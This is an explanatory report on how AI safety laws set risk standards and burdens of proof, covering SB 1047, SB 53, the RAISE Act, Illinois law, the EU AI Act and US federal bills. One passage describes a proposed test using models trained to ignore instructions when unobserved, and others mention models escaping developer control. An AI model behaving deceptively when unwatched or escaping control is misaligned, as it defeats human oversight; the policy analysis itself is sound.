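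An AI developer can better answer the worry that large neural networks are too complicated for formal methods by leaving the network unverified and requiring proofs about what it produces. Claude's October proofs worked this way, so nobody had to trust Claude in order to trust them. The same approach could work for other products that people can specify precisely, such as a circuit design or a control program for the tank.

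By late 2026, the verifier had advanced much further than the other two components. AI models can now write proofs on a scale that was impractical when Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal. Tolmach and Klaus find that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI model is safe for the public to use.

### When a proof is worth having

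A proof moves the uncertainty about a system into the proof's assumptions. In the formula for an aircraft passenger's risk, a proof that an accident is impossible removes the first term. What remains is the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the risk if it is:

(1 − c) × h.

If engineers are 99% sure of the assumptions behind a safety proof, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if those assumptions were wrong, the total risk is 1 in 100,000. A more elaborate proof from the same assumptions would not reduce it. To do that, the engineers would have to check the assumptions or make the system less dangerous if they are wrong.

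Checking assumptions instead of behaviour helps when the assumptions are easier to check. Chip makers publish detailed descriptions of how their processors should work, and thousands of programs can rely on one carefully tested model of a processor. It helps less when people have to guess at the assumptions, or when attackers can look for one that fails. A proof that a program keeps a password secret may not help if someone can work out the password from how long the program takes to run.

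In Assurance 2.0, a proof is one piece of evidence in the safety case. The developer still has to argue that the specification is the right one and that the tools are reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that whether a specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

The company with the chat model could prove that its software never sends an answer to a user before the filter has approved it, and then make a binary promise to that effect. But nobody has precisely defined a dangerous answer, so the company could not prove that the filter recognises every one. It would still need tests and a confidence level for claims about what the filter catches.

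## Which standard of safety AI laws set

Tests and safety cases can show how risky a model probably is, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable or how sure its developer has to be. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have set a legal standard for the most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it. Three American states have since passed laws that largely leave the standard to the companies. The European Union's AI Act does set requirements, but most of them depend on words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate".

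### The three wordings of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, in its final form, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill's standard of safety changed twice between March and August 2024.

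The March version of SB 1047 required developers to decide before training whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, they also had to allow for a safety margin and for later changes to the model. Developers that could exclude the possibility had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Other developers could still train the model, but they had to add safeguards and a way to shut it down, and could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

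This standard was hard to meet, even with the word "reasonably" in it, because a developer needed evidence that a model lacked a dangerous ability, and tests can miss abilities that a model has.

By June, the bill's requirements had changed. The text reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) required each developer to write a safety protocol. Following the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The protocol also had to name tests and the results that would be good enough. The bill defined reasonable assurance only by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

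The June wording set a threshold for the size of the risk ("unreasonable risk") and a confidence level for the evidence ("reasonable assurance"), but gave no number for either. A developer could not know whether a court would accept a few hundred tests without a failure or expect tens of thousands.

In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The threshold of unreasonable risk stayed the same, but the bill now regulated developers' conduct instead of setting a level of confidence they had to reach.

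Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices make a nerve agent, and the results are ambiguous. Under the March wording, the developer would have to add safeguards because it could not rule out that the model helps. Under the June wording, it would lack reasonable assurance until it had better evidence or stronger safeguards. Under the August wording, it could argue that a reasonable developer would also have released the model after the same tests.

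The final bill listed factors for courts to consider when judging that argument, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and whether it was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. The comparison with competitors would have helped a careful company, but it could also have protected a careless one if its competitors were careless too. The bill partly guarded against this by making the factors "relevant but not conclusive".

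### The campaign against "reasonable assurance"

Opponents often said the bill demanded proof. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collects claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech correctly called such proof "virtually impossible", but when they published their letter, the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty.

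The critics had a better case against the March version, which combined "exclude the possibility" with a penalty for perjury. Even so, the startup investor Y Combinator was wrong to suggest that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse, because perjury requires a statement the speaker knows is false. Under the March bill, a developer that made an honest mistake also counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

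Brookings thinks the misrepresentation probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, gave a different reason in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law. Calvin had reason to present the change as an improvement, but his explanation is sensible because judges have applied reasonable care for centuries, whereas a developer would have had to guess how much assurance was reasonable.

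Developers gained the most from the change. They already owed reasonable care under existing law, so the bill's main additions were now the written protocol, audits and state enforcement. Brookings expected less rigorous safety work and more legal certainty. The public lost a requirement that developers gather enough evidence, even if their competitors gathered less.

The August amendments also limited fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk, after Anthropic asked for no enforcement before harm occurs. Brookings took this to mean that the Attorney General could no longer sue before that point. The final text is less restrictive than that, because it applies the limit to fines and separately lists court orders to stop a violation. Calvin adds that California courts grant such orders only when an act threatens irreparable injury.

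One provision of the final bill remained stricter than reasonable care. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because the clause did not mention care, a developer that tested diligently but missed a serious danger might have met its duty of care and still broken the ban on release. A court could have avoided that result by calling a risk unreasonable only if a careful developer would have noticed it, but the veto on 29 September 2024 meant no court had to decide.

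### SB 53 makes companies follow their own policies

A year later, California adopted Wiener's much narrower Senate Bill 53, which contains no general duty to keep models safe and no ban on releasing dangerous ones. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that it became law on 29 September 2025. The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law, however capable it is.

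The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the decision to release a model. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how well the safeguards should work. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

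The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but sets no acceptable probability. A company must discuss these risks in its framework, but it can then accept them and still comply.

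The duty to comply gives legal force to specific promises. If a company's current framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, as xAI's did in August 2025, the company breaks the law by releasing a model that answers 1 in 10. Legislators would have found it hard to write such a detailed test into a statute, and it would soon have gone out of date.

The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. A commitment such as "we will consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. SB 1047 would have required companies to state their protocols' requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

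SB 53 also applies to statements of confidence. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and one happens, the catastrophe alone does not make the statement a violation. The company would lose the exemption if its managers did not believe the statement or had no good reason to believe it.

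Shortly before SB 53 passed, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law fines companies for breaking its rules, such as by failing to follow their frameworks, not for causing deaths. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the new maximum comes to $20,000 a life for a disaster that kills 50 people, but a company that carefully followed a weak framework would owe no fine under SB 53 after such a disaster. Victims might still be able to sue it under other laws.

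Supporters defend the law as a way to gather evidence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be", and that transparency would help target later rules. This is a good argument for disclosure as a first step, but it is not an argument against also banning the release of a model when its developer's own tests show an unreasonable risk. Disputes about whether companies comply with their frameworks have already begun.

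### New York drops its ban on risky releases

New York nearly enforced a standard much like SB 1047's. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required safeguards to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. It also prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025).

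Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article, removing the phrase "unreasonable risk" and the ban on deployment, and replaced it with a duty to write, publish and comply with a framework.

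Under the original wording, the state could have argued that a company should never have released a model, even if the company had followed all of its safety protocol. The state now has to find a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a failure to follow the framework. The new text mentions care only in its introductory findings, where the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Findings can help a court interpret a law, but they do not impose a duty on companies.

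The maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. One strict ban on deployment remains. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the administrative costs. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details, so the ban doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

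New York's law is slightly more demanding than California's in other ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which gives the state some basis for objecting to an empty framework. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement begins in January 2027.

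### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois adopted the same basic duty in July 2026 and added a yearly audit. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the audit requirement was the first in the country. Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must employ or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

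However, the auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. Suppose a framework says that the company will add extra safeguards before releasing any model that passes a certain hacking test. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test and added any required safeguards. But the company complies even if the test is so difficult that a dangerous model would fail it. The word "substantially" also allows small breaches, although the auditor must describe and explain any material breaches.

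Bills that take this approach have been much easier to pass than SB 1047. In 2024, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously. Developers had good reason to prefer it, because a company has far more control over whether it follows its own policy than over whether a court later finds a risk unreasonable.

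Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country. Unless Congress overrides these laws, the standard for most large American developers will therefore be a duty to keep their own promises.

### "Ensure" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 also regulates the AI systems themselves. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Article 16 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to "ensure" that the systems comply.

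Taken alone, that is an obligation of result. But the requirements contain qualifiers, so what the provider must achieve is partly a matter of judgment.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to manage risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and for many systems no outsider checks that judgment before sale. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the EU system relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. Some systems, including many medical devices, also need approval from a notified body, and national authorities can challenge a provider's judgment after a system is on the market.

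The same article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. This sounds stricter than the British test of what is reasonably practicable, because it does not mention cost. The article also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A provider must therefore choose its pass mark before the test, as the researchers did in the IDx-DR trial. The Act sets neither the pass mark nor how confident the provider must be that the system meets it.

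Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the Act requires providers to state a tool's accuracy in its instructions. Suppose the instructions for a recruitment tool state that it wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. The Act does not specify whether 5% is appropriate, but if employers find that the tool rejects 15%, they can show that the stated figure was wrong without settling what "appropriate" means.

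Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the clearest example of the move away from absolute wording. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". A single wrong label among a million pictures would have broken that rule, so almost no large data set could have met it. The final Act requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose. Providers can follow this rule, but to prove a breach, a regulator must show that the provider could have done better.

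These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

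### Practices the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the AI Act works more like the Delaney Clause. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, even if a company shows that it reduced the risk or that the benefits are large. For example, nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and a regulator does not have to prove that the database harmed anyone.

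Some of the other bans are less absolute. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Conditions like these can lead to the same arguments about likelihood and severity as a risk threshold.

The Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk requirements, also added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

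A binary rule suits an app whose main purpose is harmful, because a ban sacrifices little of value and nobody needs to estimate how often the app will cause harm. Such a rule is much harder to write for a general chat model, because a ban on explaining chemistry, for example, would also affect millions of students.

### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies with the most powerful ones must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. The Act does not specify how far they must reduce these risks. It presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

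A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out a procedure that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the Code, a company first identifies its model's systemic risks, which must include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each one, it sets acceptance criteria in advance and explains why they are suitable. These criteria include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and a company may add estimates of the risk itself. The company then tests the model, compares the results with its criteria and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may go ahead with development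 or release only if they are.

Under the Code, the comparison must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose a company decides that a chat model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a test of practical chemistry. With earlier models, users found better prompts after release, which raised scores by about ten points. The company might then treat any model that scores 70% or more as dangerous.

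A safety margin makes a threshold stricter to allow for doubt about the evidence. A company with poor tests should need a wider margin, which gives it a reason to improve them. Unlike the sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped from its policy, the Code's margin has no fixed size and need only be "appropriate". A company can therefore set a margin more easily, but a regulator will find it harder to prove that the margin is too small.

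The promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable is binary, but each company sets its own criteria, as under the Seoul commitments. Here, however, the Commission can examine a company's reasoning, demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines. It can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation of the American state laws.

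### The laws compared

The table gives SB 1047 in its final form and the RAISE Act as amended. Each EU fine is the higher of the two amounts.

| Law | What the company must do | Threshold | Who decides | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A court | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, then 30% for later violations |
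| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and comply with it | The company's own | The company sets the threshold, and a court decides whether it complied | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a detailed framework and comply with it | The company's own | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Publish a framework, comply with it and hire an auditor every year | The company's own | As in California, with an auditor's report on compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
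| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Ensure that the system meets the requirements | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | The provider, sometimes a notified body, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Under the Code, the company's own criteria plus a safety margin | The company, then the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
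| EU AI Act, banned practices | Not engage in the practice | None for some bans, likely significant harm for others | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

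## Who has to prove that an AI system is safe

A developer and a regulator can agree on a safety limit and still disagree about whether a model meets it. Evidence about the most serious AI risks is usually limited, so legislators who assign the burden of proof often decide the outcome of such disputes before anyone has tested a model.

### Three failures in 100 tests

Suppose the law lets a chat model give a dangerous answer to at most 1 in 100 malicious requests. Testers make 100 independent attempts and get three dangerous answers. The best estimate of the failure rate is 3%, three times the limit.

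If a model fails three of 100 tests and the limit is a 1% failure rate, whichever side has to prove its case with 95% confidence loses. The regulator can't show that the model exceeds the limit, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would fail three or more times in about 8% of such sets of tests, and the regulator needs a result that would occur no more than 5% of the time. The developer can't show that the model meets the limit, and couldn't have done so even with no failures, because 100 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

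| Failures in 100 tests | Regulator must prove the limit is exceeded | Developer must prove the limit is met |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The model stays on the market | The model stays off the market |
| 4 or more | The model comes off the market | The model stays off the market |

When a model fails fewer than four times, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and either choice leads to mistakes. If the regulator bears it, a model that fails 2% of the time, twice the limit, will pass the test about 86% of the time. If the developer bears it, the model must complete at least 299 tests without a failure, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has about a 22% chance of doing so.

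With 10,000 tests, the regulator would win if the model failed 118 or more, and the developer would win if it failed 83 or fewer, so the burden of proof would matter only for models close to the limit. But nobody can test 10,000 times whether a model leads to a mass killing.

A lower standard of proof would also help the regulator. Three failures are nearly four times as likely from a model that fails 3% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. A court could well find it more likely than not that the model exceeds the limit, unless there was good reason beforehand to expect a low failure rate.

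### Where existing laws put the burden

In 1978 the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest feasible limit. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the Benzene case.

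The lead opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, put the burden on OSHA to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. Stevens thought that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

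OSHA gathered more evidence and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. This time it estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989) estimated that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

British workplace safety law splits the burden of proof. Once the prosecution has proved its part, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires the employer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers choose to run their businesses and know better than prosecutors what they could have done about the risks. The offence also carried no prison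 sentence at the time.

A licensing system makes the applicant persuade the regulator before anyone is harmed. The FDA can refuse to approve a high-risk medical device because the evidence is inconclusive, without showing that the device is dangerous. The device stays off the market if the FDA does nothing, whereas OSHA's inaction left workers breathing benzene at the old limit.

### Standards of proof in words and numbers

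Legislators usually describe the standard of proof in words, and people may not apply the words as intended. In experiments published in 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors one of the three main American standards. Some jurors got the usual legal definition, and others were told they had to be 51%, 71% or 91% certain. Jurors given the numbers found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose, as the law intends, but the legal definitions did not have this effect.

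Mock jurors are a limited guide to how judges or technical regulators would behave. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that phrases such as "reasonable assurance" will produce the level of proof legislators intended.

A law that required a numerical confidence level would have to define it, because "95% confidence" can mean either that an unsafe model would pass the test at most 5% of the time or that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

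### The affirmative safety proposal

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues propose regulating AI through a system like licensing, in which developers of high-risk AI would have to show that they keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The paper doesn't say what period these limits cover, which matters because a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year allows ten times as much risk over a decade as the same limit for the whole decade.

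No developer could demonstrate such a figure by experiment, because it cannot release a model 300,000 times and count how many releases lead to catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest combining several kinds of evidence. The developer would test the model's behaviour, study its internal workings and examine the training process. It would also show that it has good security, a sound safety culture and plans for emergencies.

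One proposed test uses up to 100 models that give identical answers to a chosen set of questions. An unknown number of them are deceptive, trained to ignore instructions when nobody seems to be watching. The developer has to identify these by examining only the models' internals. If it can't, it has little basis for claiming that it would notice deception in its own product.

Under this approach, poor understanding of a system counts against the developer. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger disaster. The shuttle's seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident, but Feynman observed that this did not guarantee the next flight would avoid one unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

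Nobody could have met this burden for a very capable model in 2024. Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on model internals that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and they knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. A regulator that applied their limits strictly would in effect have banned such models. A ban might have been the right policy, but legislators should debate it as a ban.

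### Why Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic set itself a milder burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model would not significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial where participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

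Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It could not do the same for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it. It released Opus 4 with filters against weapons-related answers and tighter security for the model's weights. It called these measures precautionary and said it might relax them if further study showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need them.

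Anthropic added some safeguards because the result was unclear, but it still released the model. A developer can accept a heavy burden of proof more easily when the consequences of not meeting it are moderate. If the developer had to withdraw the model, it would have a much stronger motive to interpret doubtful results in its own favour. Anthropic also judged its own evidence, so this example does not show how the rule would work if a regulator and a developer disagreed.

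### Two rival bills in Congress

Anthropic has proposed a very different rule for governments. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

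Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

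The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days after a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent.

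The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary would also decide whether there was enough of it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding, on current facts, that the risk remained. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

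Both bills formally put the burden of proof on the government, but they would often lead to opposite results. Suppose government scientists believe that a model can help hackers shut down a power grid, and the developer's scientists disagree. A judge who could not tell who was right would leave the model available under Anthropic's draft, but would probably uphold the government's final order under the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary suspend the model while the dispute continued.

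The word "imminent" may also matter less in the FRONTIER Act than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model is available, even if any disaster would come much later.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test much like the FDA's. The verifiers could not block a release themselves, but according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, they would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. If a model fell short after being verified, its verifier would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the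 developer failed to make.

Anthropic's draft also requires independent evaluators, but they would not need a licence. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Weak audits would give the department less evidence to take to court, making the government's burden of proof harder to meet.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The best argument for requiring a court's approval is that a government could use safety as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim, a critic of the draft, thinks Anthropic wrote it to protect itself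 after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer less protection against such abuse, because the suspension would take effect before a court could normally review it.

OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports. This is some evidence that the reviews are workable, although OpenAI may also prefer them to having to prove safety before release.

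Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would ban deployment of an advanced system unless its developer complied with the bill's duties. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The duties include taking part in a government testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge. A duty to take part in tests makes the developer responsible for producing evidence, without necessarily requiring its system to pass.

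The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 deals with what happens once the government has decided to act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

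### Evidence before release in Britain

Britain has no general law that makes developers prove frontier models safe. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) explains that the government has relied on other measures, including the AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. The Institute is not a regulator and companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so a developer can release a model even if the Institute considers it unsafe.

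The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legislation in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British system, including a lack of "safety-proof evidence before release" and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Requiring such evidence would make the developer act first, as in a licensing system.

The committee also wants definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Without them, a developer would not know what it had to prove, and a regulator could not consistently decide whether the developer had proved it. The committee thinks these decisions should ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament.

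In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee complained that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. It wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. The same reasoning supports requiring developers to provide the evidence of safety, since they can test and change a model before anyone else uses it.

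Ministers have been less enthusiastic. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This works for a hospital's diagnostic tool, because a health regulator can inspect the hospital, but it helps little with a model that criminals use to write malware, because they will not submit to inspection.

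### The cost of each mistake

How much proof to demand depends partly on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Write p for the chance that a model is dangerous, L for the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and D for the loss from holding back a safe one. Holding the model back has the lower expected cost if

p × L > (1 − p) × D,

which is the same as p > D / (D + L).

If releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one would be equally harmful, a regulator should hold back only a model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as harmful, the regulator should hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. It then makes sense to require the developer to prove safety, because a regulator that had to prove danger would let through many models that are not worth the risk.

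Delay can do a lot of harm, though. If a model that finds software flaws spends months in review, attacks it could have prevented may happen in that time, and a small company may run out of money while it waits. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never notice a benefit they postponed. Delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the time to improve the tests or safeguards, or to prepare for the model's release.

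Developers also object that they cannot prove a negative. This is a good objection to a law requiring proof that a model can never cause harm, but developers can support narrower claims, such as that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of a certain kind succeed. A regulator that puts the burden on developers should therefore specify in advance what evidence is enough, because otherwise it can refuse any model by asking for one more test.

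The government has a harder task if it bears the burden of proof, because the developer holds the model, the training records and most of the test results. A developer that runs few tests then leaves the government with less evidence to use against it, whereas it would weaken its own case if it had to prove safety. The developer also benefits from delay when the government has to prove danger. OSHA took seven years to restore its benzene limit after the Supreme Court struck it down, while a new AI model can be out of date within months.

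Legislators could split the burden of proof, as British workplace law does. A developer might have to provide the results of specified tests before release. The regulator would then have to explain why they were not good enough. The developer's burden could be heavier for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model on its own servers, because it can shut down a service but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

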